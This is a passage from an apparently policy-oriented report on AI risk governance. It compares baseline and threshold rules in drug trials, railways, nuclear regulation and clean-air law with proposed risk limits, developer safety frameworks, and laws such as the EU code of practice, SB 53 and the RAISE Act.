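Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated long series of trials. They varied how good the new drugs were and how researchers chose the comparison drug and allowed for uncertainty about its effect. Biocreep was rare except when the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. For example, an antibiotic may work less well than in its original trials because bacteria have become resistant. A new drug could then match it and still be little better than no treatment.

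Published trials suggest that the average new drug does about as well as the standard treatment. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala and colleagues, 2010) combined 170 published trials and found that the risk of a bad outcome with the new treatments was 0.994 times the risk with the standard ones, with a 95% interval from 0.978 to 1.010. Among the new treatments that passed, 58% did slightly better than the standard treatment and 42% did slightly worse. Soonawala and colleagues warned that companies may not have published unfavourable trials, which would make new treatments look better than they are.

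The margins may not be what prevents a decline in treatment effects. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, set out to estimate the true effects of new treatments from every eligible trial registered between 2000 and 2007. The later study of registered and published trials concluded, as its title states, that the choice of margin does not protect against such a decline on average. A margin limits how much worse any one drug is likely to be, while the average depends on which drugs companies bring to trial. If companies mostly test drugs they expect to be as good as the current ones, the average will not fall much even with wide margins.

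None of these studies followed a real series of drugs from first to last. They are good evidence that new treatments are not usually worse than old ones, but weaker evidence that no particular series has gotten worse.

### Railways and the principle of no increase

European railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new railway system to carry no more risk overall than an equivalent existing one. The principle came from France, and the European railway safety standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

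The word "overall" lets designers trade one risk for another. A driverless metro might create a new danger of software failure, as long as it removes at least as much danger from driver error. If the old system causes 4 deaths per billion passenger journeys from driver error and 2 from other causes, the new one could cause 1 from software failure and 5 from other causes and just pass. The total would still be 6, although different passengers may be most at risk.

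A series of approvals under this rule cannot produce risk creep if engineers estimate the risks correctly. If R(n) is the risk of system n, the rule requires

R(n) ≤ R(n−1)

and so R(n) can never exceed R(0). Any improvement also becomes the minimum standard for the next system. If the risk falls from 6 deaths per billion journeys to 4, a later system must achieve 4, whereas a fixed baseline would allow it to return to 6. With a tolerance of zero, a moving baseline is therefore the stricter of the two.

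The 510(k) route also formally has a tolerance of zero, but the FDA often accepted a similar design as evidence of equal safety. Railway engineers applying GAMAB are supposed to compare the systems' risks directly. EU Regulation 402/2013, which covers the assessment of changes to railways, also restricts which existing system can serve as the reference. It must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. The three hips at the start of the ASR XL's ancestry would not have met such a condition. An independent body must also assess whether the company carried out the process properly.

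Engineers can't apply the principle when no equivalent system exists, and must then use established technical standards or estimate the risk directly. The principle usually concerns the risk per journey or per kilometre, so total deaths can still rise if more people travel. Accidents on modern railways are so rare that engineers must partly calculate the risk of a new system instead of observing it, and errors in those calculations could lead them to approve a slightly riskier system. Deaths on European railways have fallen over the long term, but it is hard to say how much GAMAB contributed. Most of the people killed are trespassers or users of level crossings, whose safety often depends little on the design of a new train or signalling system.

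### What carries over to AI

| Field | Increase in risk or loss of benefit allowed | Reference | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (510(k)) | None on paper, though similarity often stands in for measured safety | Almost any device legally on sale | The FDA |
| Drugs (non-inferiority trials) | Up to a stated margin | The current treatment, with its advantage over placebo | Drug regulators |
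| Railways (GAMAB) | None overall | An equivalent system in service | Safety authorities, with independent assessors |
| Frontier AI | Usually unspecified | Chosen by the developer | Usually the developer |

AI developers could fairly easily adopt the explicit tolerance and the burden of proof used in drug trials. A drug company must show that any loss of benefit is smaller than a stated margin, so a small or careless trial usually counts against the company. The equivalence tests proposed for AI uplift trials would place the same burden on developers, if they stated the largest increase they would accept.

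A fixed reference is harder to adopt for AI. Placebo works well as a fixed reference because researchers have measured how patients do on it, and for many illnesses those results change slowly. The nearest equivalent for AI is a group of people with no AI or with the tools of 2023, and those conditions are becoming difficult to recreate. The hip implants also show that a reference needs evidence of its own, and METR made the same point in criticizing Anthropic's February report.

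Biocreep was rare in simulations as long as the comparison drug kept working as it had before. AI developers can't count on that stability, because a model's risk can rise after its release. A new model could then match the old one's current risk and still be riskier than the old one was when it passed review.

A regulator makes a difference because it can change the rules or order a product off the market, as the FDA eventually did with some meshes. But regulators can be slow. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for moving high-risk devices to full approval, and the work was still unfinished 22 years later. Regulators also depend on data about products in use. Joint registries could identify a bad hip implant because thousands of patients had one and about one in eight needed another operation. No registry could identify an AI model with a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe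 by counting catastrophes. It could record near misses and successful misuse, but these records would help most with common harms and least with the rarest.

Comparison works best when the new product does the same job as the old one. A new hip implant replaces the same joint, and a new train carries passengers between the same stations. A new frontier model, however, is valuable largely because it can do things its predecessor couldn't, and some of those abilities may be dangerous. The 510(k) rule that a device raising different questions of safety cannot pass by comparison is useful here. Applied strictly to AI, it would send a model with a new dangerous ability to a full review of its absolute risk. But the da Vinci robot shows how far a series of small steps can stretch the definition of the same job.

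GAMAB could in principle apply to AI, but it would be demanding. With every release, the developer would have to improve its safeguards enough to offset the new model's greater capabilities, and either withdraw the older model or safeguard it equally well.

The drug regulator's reason for allowing a margin above zero is also hard to apply to AI models. A slightly less effective drug may have fewer side effects, and a patient can refuse it. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack may never have used the model, and nobody will have asked them whether its benefits were worth the extra risk.

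## Absolute limits on risk

A government or a developer can also decide in advance how much total risk it will accept, and refuse any model that would exceed that amount. Such a limit doesn't depend on what other models exist, so a long series of small increases eventually reaches it. But it is hard to connect a limit on rare disasters to something a developer can test before a release.

### From a limit to a test

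Whoever sets the limit first names a harm and its highest acceptable probability per year. Analysts then model the ways AI could contribute to the harm and estimate the chance of success at each step. From this, they can work out which abilities would push the risk above the limit, and how effective safeguards would have to be to keep the risk from an AI model with those abilities below it.

In an invented example, a government decides that the chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below 0.1% a year. Its analysts expect 10 groups a year to attempt one. Each group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, then a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, a chance p of producing the weapon and a 10% chance of delivering it. The annual risk is then approximately

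10 × 50% × 10% × p × 10% = 0.05 × p

Without AI, a group has a 0.2% chance of producing the weapon, and the annual risk is 0.01%. The annual risk reaches the 0.1% limit when a group's chance is 2%, so the analysts set the capability threshold at a model that would give a group that chance. A model that raised the chance to 10% would bring the annual risk to 0.5%, five times the limit. Its developer could release it only with safeguards that denied its help to about 82% of the groups.

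If a competitor's model had already raised p to 2%, no allowance would remain, so a new model that raised p further would fail. A review with a moving baseline would instead measure the new model's added risk from that 2%.

The threshold is hard to test. If the true success rate with a model were 2%, there would still be about a 36% chance that an uplift trial with 50 participants using the model would produce no successes.

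### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three things that a limit can apply to.

| Limit on | What the developer measures | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are unreliable | To help decide where capability thresholds belong |
| Capability | What the model can do | Leaves out attackers and society's defences | As the main trigger for stronger safeguards |
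| Computing power | Operations used in training | Only loosely related to danger | As a first filter for models that need scrutiny |

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". An American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its reporting duties until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

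Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until risk estimates improve, companies use risk limits to inform release decisions but rely mainly on capability thresholds to make them. A company might then keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, because the model has large benefits or the estimates look doubtful. That flexibility is reasonable while the science is weak, but a risk limit that a company can set aside does not guarantee a maximum level of risk.

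Older industries use numerical limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

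A limit per flight hour does not cap the total number of these failures. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number doubles, even though every aircraft still meets the standard. Similarly, under a limit per AI model, twenty models that each add a permitted 0.01% a year would together create a yearly risk of about 0.2%. A yearly limit for all models together would cap the total, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among developers.

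Limits for separate dangers can also add up to more than anyone intended. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 regulators replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which made the permitted total explicit but kept it about the same.

AI developers can't simply copy a risk limit from another field, because limits vary widely between fields. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

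### A calculation for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) worked through such a calculation for cyberattacks. They took their starting figure from research on the cost of cybercrime, but most of the other inputs are their own assumptions. They call these illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this amount among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each kind they then estimated what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add:

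added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For example, they assume that large companies' networks face 50,000 ransomware attacks a year and that the model would add 10%, or 5,000 attacks. They put the chance of success at 60%, because Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 runs of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. At $4 million each, the 3,000 additional successful attacks would cause $12 billion in added harm a year.

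All ten kinds together come to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public service. The researchers used a limit of $1 billion a year, taken from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Staying below that limit would require safeguards to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public service gives them.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
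|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with misuse filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Approved users | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime, and the other inputs could be wrong by more. When the researchers estimated the chance of a successful network attack by multiplying the chances of its separate stages, they got 8.4% instead of 60%. At 8.4%, the ransomware attacks would add about $1.7 billion, which is still above the limit.

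Other errors could make the total too high or too low. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the harm from low-skill attacks, the total for a public service would fall to $30.7 billion. The calculation also counts only extra attempts, but existing attackers may become more successful. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attacks also succeeded 60% of the time, instead of the assumed 50%, they would add another $20 billion.

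More fundamentally, the limit barely distinguishes between models. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, because most of the total comes from the assumption that AI leads to 10% to 20% more phishing and other low-skill crime. Taken literally, the limit would rule out public access to much weaker models. The $1 billion figure is also a poor match for the harm, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. California's figure is for a single incident, while their estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

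The calculation is more useful for showing what auditors should measure. The low figure for approved users depends on guesses about how often attackers get past identity checks, take over accounts or steal the model. Data on those failures would help more in deciding whether restricted access is safe enough than a better estimate of the cost of cybercrime.

Anterola and colleagues do not derive their proposed capability threshold from the dollar limit. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the simulated attack even once within a fixed compute budget. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview passed this threshold in April 2026, and none of the earlier models listed had. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack in each run has about a 40% chance of passing the threshold in ten runs and a 64% chance in twenty, so the researchers want evaluators to fix the number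 of runs in advance.

For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence is too thin to support any limit. Analysts can correct their estimates of cybercrime using new data every day, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have no such data on how often people attempt them with AI, how often those attempts succeed or how many people would die.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the pace of AI progress rather than an estimate of harm. A model crosses it by speeding up progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. That would produce an extra year of progress, as would doubling the pace for a year.

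### Proposals from Berkeley and Oxford

In 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for "intolerable" risks in a wider set of eight areas, including discrimination and mass unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They would rather set rough thresholds now than wait for perfect ones, and they want each to include a margin of safety. For open-weight models, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of human experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came close to expert level on the company's test of laboratory troubleshooting, so it would probably have failed that standard, regardless of how capable Kimi K2 already was.

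Few of the Berkeley thresholds include a probability. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on whether a model is substantially more useful for an attack than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. This baseline contains no AI models, so the release of another dangerous model would not loosen the threshold. Raman and colleagues would ideally add likelihoods to all their thresholds. They note that a beginner's access to dangerous knowledge might be tolerable if the chance of carrying out an attack were almost zero. Because nobody can reliably estimate that chance, they set the threshold earlier.

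The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts to discuss a more numerical approach. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends sorting AI systems into levels of expected harm, each with safeguards that the developer must apply. Where possible, the boundaries between levels would be expressed as an X% chance of a harm of size Y. In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

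They would leave a buffer below each boundary, and make it larger where measurements are less precise. If the limit were 1% and an estimate could be three times too low, any system with an estimated risk above about 0.33% would count as over the limit. For dangers that are hard to quantify, such as damage to the information environment, developers would describe scenarios and judge how far each had come true. If that proved impossible, they would use capabilities instead.

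Developers would assess a model repeatedly, from before its main training until after its release. A newly discovered way around its safeguards could then move the model into a higher tier, even if the model had not changed.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Errors multiply when a risk estimate combines the probabilities of several steps. If an analyst puts the chance of success at each of five steps at half its true value, the estimated risk will be 1/32 of the true risk. A developer that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates and giving each step to different assessors, which would make it harder for anyone to aim for a convenient total.

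Some critics think developers should publish risk estimates even if they are guesses. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five frameworks that companies had published by early 2025. It appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper found that none of the companies stated how much risk they would accept after applying their safeguards. A company that goes ahead without a number has still judged the risk acceptable, but outsiders cannot examine that judgement. The paper contrasts this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

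This is a strong argument for publishing risk estimates, but a weaker one for using them to decide whether to release a model. If the plausible range runs from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit, a developer could release the model if it needed only a best estimate below the limit, but not if it had to leave the Oxford buffer.

A capability threshold tied to a fixed baseline avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for models that give novices more help making known biological or chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021 did. To apply it, OpenAI has to measure what a model can do, but not how many people will misuse it. Somebody still had to decide that models below the threshold are safe enough, and that decision relies on an estimate of risk, even if nobody wrote it down.

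That estimate can also go out of date while the threshold stays the same. In the invented example, if 30 groups a year attempted an attack instead of 10, a model exactly at the 2% threshold would create an annual risk of 0.3%, three times the limit. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising as models improve, but it doesn't show whether the threshold was set at the right level.

### Will the limit hold?

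A company that sets its own limit can relax it when a model is about to exceed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe what happened at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded these thresholds on tests of hacking skills, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

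Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research became vaguer in the same year. In February the company gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example, but in September it referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

Outsiders could spot both changes because the earlier versions were specific. With a moving baseline, the standard can loosen without anyone editing a document. A precise limit makes backsliding easier to see, but the company can still weaken the limit while it controls the text. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them.

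### Do limits ignore benefits?

A strict limit could block a model whose benefits far outweigh its dangers. Regulators could address this by considering benefits when they choose the limit. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because company revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

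Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits matter, but would focus on harm until researchers can measure both well enough to compare them. Raman and colleagues argue that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to provide guidance on weighing benefits against lesser risks. The nuclear industry's two risk limits offer a similar compromise. Between the limits, costs and benefits affect how far operators must reduce a risk, but no benefit excuses a risk above the upper limit.

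### Does one developer's restraint help?

If one developer respects a limit and its competitors don't, total risk may hardly fall. Anthropic made this argument when it gave up its unilateral commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable. The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control than for deliberate misuse.

Even for misuse, the argument supports applying a limit to every developer rather than having no limit. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies together, while most discussion is about each company's procedures. Someone has to manage a shared limit. If five developers divide a total risk allowance of 0.1% a year equally, each gets 0.02%. A sixth with the same allowance would bring the total to 0.12%, unless a regulator reduced everyone's share.

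Anterola and colleagues argue that common minimum thresholds would reduce the pressure on careful companies to match careless ones. They acknowledge that no institution can yet enforce such thresholds across the industry.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring an absolute standard. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice finalized in July 2025. For the main kinds of severe risk, developers who sign the code must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and leave a safety margin. They must also justify that their criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by those criteria. But the code sets no maximum probability of harm, and each developer proposes its own tiers, so two companies could follow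 it with very different limits.

The code also allows some comparisons. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its developer can skip certain steps, such as independent outside evaluation. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different dangers. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared.

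The requirement for a full assessment should prevent long chains of approvals, because a model that relied on its similarity to another cannot easily become the reference for the next model. The exception for older models offers less protection. It resembles the 510(k) rule that accepted medical devices from before 1976 as a starting point, although the code excludes a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

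The code exempts a developer from the commitment to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would usually gain little by stealing such a model. But the baseline rises as open-weight models improve, so the exemption will cover more capable models, including some that would once have needed protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law does not say how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as material. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds, and must follow it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Anterola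 and colleagues note that a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework but not for exceeding a shared limit. A company with a precise limit therefore takes a greater legal risk than one with a vague limit.

SB 53 also contains a comparison with other sources of information. Information that a model provides does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in substantially similar form from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic drew the same distinction in its first safety policy in 2023.

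The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set an absolute limit, though not a numerical one, by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, the legislature and the governor agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, with the same thresholds of harm and the same reliance on developers' own frameworks.

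The federal government has not yet chosen between the two approaches. The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, Reuters reported in December. It is not yet known whether those standards will contain an absolute limit or a relative one. They could also contain neither and govern only how a company makes its decisions, without setting how much risk it may accept.

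### How developers define acceptable risk

These laws rely heavily on companies' own frameworks, so their effect depends on how clearly the frameworks define acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

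Meta scored highest of the companies on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated the highest probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI uses a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither gives a probability, so either framework could be consistent with a 1-in-10 or a 1-in-a-million chance of such a harm.

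The companies may manage risk better than their low scores suggest, because Stelling and colleagues judged only written commitments and a company may do more than it promises. The criteria came from a framework that SaferAI itself had helped to develop. The assessment also covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the rewritten one.

Part of the problem may be that good methods don't yet exist. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Other gaps look easier to close. None of the twelve sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Without that figure or a maximum probability, outsiders cannot check whether a company's safeguards keep risk at a level it considers acceptable.

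## Rules that limit both each increase and the total

A rule can limit how much risk each release adds and also how high the total may go. Release n then passes only if it meets two conditions:

R(n) − R(n−1) ≤ t

R(n) ≤ L

Here t is the tolerance for one release, and L is the highest total risk the rule allows. The limit on the total stops risk creep. The tolerance stops one release from adding all the risk still allowed under L before anyone has seen how people misuse the earlier models. It also restrains the developer even if the estimate of total risk is wrong, as it could easily be for AI. Two American regulators have long combined limits in roughly this way, one for changes to nuclear plants and the other for air pollution.

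### Changes to nuclear plants

The operator of a nuclear plant may ask to make a change that slightly raises the chance of an accident, such as inspecting some equipment less often. In 1998 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Regulatory Guide 1.174 on how to judge such requests. The NRC has revised it three times, most recently as *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

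The operator estimates the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core before and after the change. It normally uses a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the chains of failures that could cause an accident and how often each would occur. The larger the increase, the more the operator must show about the plant's existing risk.

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | When the NRC will consider the change |
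|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Even if nobody has calculated the plant's total risk |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Not normally |

A parallel set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to the chance of a large early release of radioactive material. The operator must also keep enough backup protection and monitor the effects of the change.

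Suppose a change would add 5 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC would consider the change at a plant where that chance is already 50 in a million, because the new total of 55 is below the limit of 100 in a million. It would not consider the same increase at a plant where the chance is already 200 in a million.

The NRC expects the plant's risk model to include the effects of earlier changes, so that small changes don't accumulate unnoticed. If the model leaves some out, the operator should list the calculated risk increase from each. When a request is close to a limit, the operator should also report the combined effect of past changes and the trend in total risk. The NRC wants evidence that operators use their models to find ways to reduce risk as well as to justify increases.

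The guide has gaps. An operator could split an increase of 5 in a million into six parts, each below 1 in a million, to avoid having to show the plant's total risk, although the list of past changes should reveal the split. The NRC calls the boundaries between the categories "intentionally blurry", and operators may use other methods to justify a change. The limits apply to each reactor separately, so, like aviation's limit per flight hour, they don't cap the total risk for the country.

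The NRC chose not to allow larger increases at plants that were safer than the law requires, because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI.

### Air that is cleaner than the law requires

American clean-air law has a separate programme for places where the air is cleaner than national standards require. The Environmental Protection Agency's guide, *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*, explains that the national standard is a ceiling on pollution, while an *increment* is the largest increase allowed above an area's baseline. The increment keeps clean air from deteriorating to the level the standard allows.

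highest level allowed = the lower of (baseline + increment) and the national standard

Suppose the national standard for a pollutant is 150 micrograms per cubic metre and the increment is 30. In an area with a baseline of 40, the concentration may rise to 70, but in an area with a baseline of 135 it may rise only to 150, which uses half of the increment.

The baseline is the pollutant's concentration in the area when the first large new source of that pollutant applies for a permit, and it does not change afterward. *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the federal rule in the eCFR, requires an applicant to show that its emissions, combined with all other relevant increases and reductions, would not exceed either limit. Splitting a project into small parts should therefore not help an applicant get around the limits.

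State and local agencies track how much of each increment has been used. According to the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Increment Tracking*, both state and federal rules require this. In its *PSD Increment Consumption Status Report* (2008), the air district for the San Francisco Bay Area compared yearly emissions with those of its baseline years. Sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen between 1980 and 2005, and nitrogen dioxide emissions between 1988 and 2005. The district took this as evidence that it had not exceeded its increments. The evidence is indirect, because pollution can rise near a new factory while emissions across the district fall.

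Regulators have often kept much weaker accounts than the rule suggests. Stensvaag (2006), a law professor, found in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* that agencies rarely measured or recorded the baseline, avoided specifying the resulting ceilings, and checked compliance with computer models instead of air measurements. A federal court had ruled in 1979 that Congress required monitoring, but EPA continued to argue that it was often unnecessary. Stensvaag concluded that regulators ran the programme to leave as much room as possible for industrial growth.

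In one of his examples, a factory has a permit to emit 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, enough to use 16 micrograms of the increment. If the factory has recently emitted only 300 tons, the agency may count just 8 micrograms when a second company applies. The first factory can still increase its emissions to 600 tons later. If the agency counts only recent emissions each time it issues a permit, the permits together can allow more pollution than the increment does.

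Small contributions can also escape a full analysis. EPA's draft manual did not require one if a project would add no more than 1 microgram to the yearly average. Twenty projects that each added 0.9 micrograms at the same place would add 18 in total, and none would need a full analysis. EPA (2010) introduced similar screening levels for fine particles, along with an exemption from monitoring for small sources. A 2013 court decision ended the monitoring exemption for fine particles.

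AI regulators could easily repeat both mistakes. They might assign little risk to a model that only a few partners can use, although its developer could later open it to everyone. And if reviewers ignored every increase in risk too small to detect, their total would leave out the combined effect of a long series of such increases.

### The 18 releases under combined rules

Without a cap, the invented series of 18 releases, each adding 0.05 percentage points, raises the annual risk from 0.10% to 1.00%. A total cap of 0.40% stops the series at release 7, as the fixed baseline did.

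A fixed cap can stop a developer abruptly. Having already paid to train release 7, the developer would have a strong reason to lobby for a higher cap. A more gradual rule would let each release use at most a tenth of the room left below a cap of 1%:

permitted increase = (1% − R(n−1)) ÷ 10

The first release may then add 0.09 points, but the eighteenth only about 0.015. The risk after n releases is

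R(n) = 1% − 0.9% × 0.9ⁿ

which comes to about 0.86% after 18 releases. The risk gets ever closer to 1% but never reaches it. This is less of an improvement than it may seem, because the rule starts out looser than the original tolerance. The level of the cap matters more than the shrinking steps. With a cap of 0.40%, the same rule would hold the risk to about 0.35%.

A developer could also copy the NRC by letting each release add up to 0.05 percentage points of risk while the total is below 0.40%, and up to 0.005 points after that. The risk would still rise after release 6, but very slowly.

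| Rule | Annual risk after 6 releases | After 12 | After 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.05 points, total cap of 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| A tenth of the room left below 1% | 0.52% | 0.75% | 0.86% |
| The same, but never more than 0.05 points | 0.40% | 0.67% | 0.83% |
| Steps of 0.05 points below 0.40%, then 0.005 | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.46% |
| At most 0.10 points a year, with six releases a year | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |

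The figures assume developers add all the risk the rule permits. An advantage of the yearly limit is that extra releases don't raise the total faster. By contrast, under the rule that allows a tenth of the remaining room, a developer who made 36 releases in the three years instead of 18 would bring the risk to 0.98%. But a yearly limit alone only delays risk creep, since at 0.10 points a year the risk would still reach 1.00% after nine years.

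### Stating the baseline and testing against an old one

Alaga and Chen recommend naming the baseline, being more open about risk factors and preparing to reduce total risk, but they do not recommend a cap. Williams and colleagues planned further policy briefs on how industry and governments could address the problems of using competitors as a baseline. None appears to have been published by early December 2026, although GovAI, their research centre, mentions the first one in its 2025 annual report.

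Stating the baseline takes almost no extra work, because the developer already knows what it compared the model with. It would hurt companies that benefit from leaving the baseline vague, such as one whose model looks harmless next to a competitor's but dangerous next to the tools of 2023.

The clean-air record suggests that developers should publish not only a date but also the measurements behind it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows one way to produce them. It first estimates each part of an attack scenario as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much language models add.

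Retesting against a fixed older baseline would show the accumulated change in risk. Developers could run quick tests at every release, and outside evaluators could run larger ones once or twice a year. Both would need old models that still work, tests that new models haven't saturated, and comparison groups that have no access to newer AI. Old open-weight models would be easier to preserve, because a developer can't withdraw or quietly update copies that others have kept. But they would be an imperfect record of a past year if that year's best models were closed.

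*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting a model whenever its developer materially changes its training data, its tools or the way it is released. Retesting catches changes to a single model, but comparing each version with the last can still miss a gradual rise in risk. Raman and colleagues reject using a developer's previous open-weight release as the baseline for judging the next one, calling this a "slippery slope".

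Small developers would find it hardest to afford large trials, and careful developers would be at a disadvantage if competitors ignored the old baseline. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could instead commit to standards as strict as the industry's current baseline and share information about their safeguards. This would be fairer to careful companies, but the standard would weaken if the industry's baseline did.

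### Reporting and limiting the accumulated change

To report accumulated change, a developer would state how much risk it has added since a fixed date, as well as since its last release. Each developer could report its own figure, but somebody else would have to combine these figures and account for overlap between models. Williams and colleagues worry that no regulator or other body monitors total risk across the industry.

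Most of the data needed to apply these rules is missing. Stelling and colleagues found that none of twelve developers published probability or severity scores for the risks they had identified. Nine of the twelve monitored only two to four kinds of risk, so their accounts would leave out increases in other kinds. Anthropic reports both absolute and marginal risk, but it describes them in words, which are hard to add up.

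Self-reported figures would also need checking. METR discounted the staff survey in Anthropic's February report partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as negative. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, while four of the nine companies it graded received an F. A total that depended on those four companies' own figures would be very unreliable.

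This kind of report would put developers with a long history at a disadvantage, because their totals would look worse than a newcomer's. It would also put honest developers at a disadvantage if careless competitors reported lower figures. A common method and outside checks would reduce the second problem but not the first, though the disadvantage to developers with a long history is arguably fair.

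A yearly limit on the increase in total risk would give society time to strengthen its defences and evaluators time to notice mistakes. A regulator would have to estimate the total risk at two dates by the same method, which nobody can yet do reliably. The regulator could instead limit the growth of a measured capability, but this would ignore changes in safeguards and in the number of attackers. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed limiting the speed of AI development, which is easier to observe than risk but only loosely related to it.

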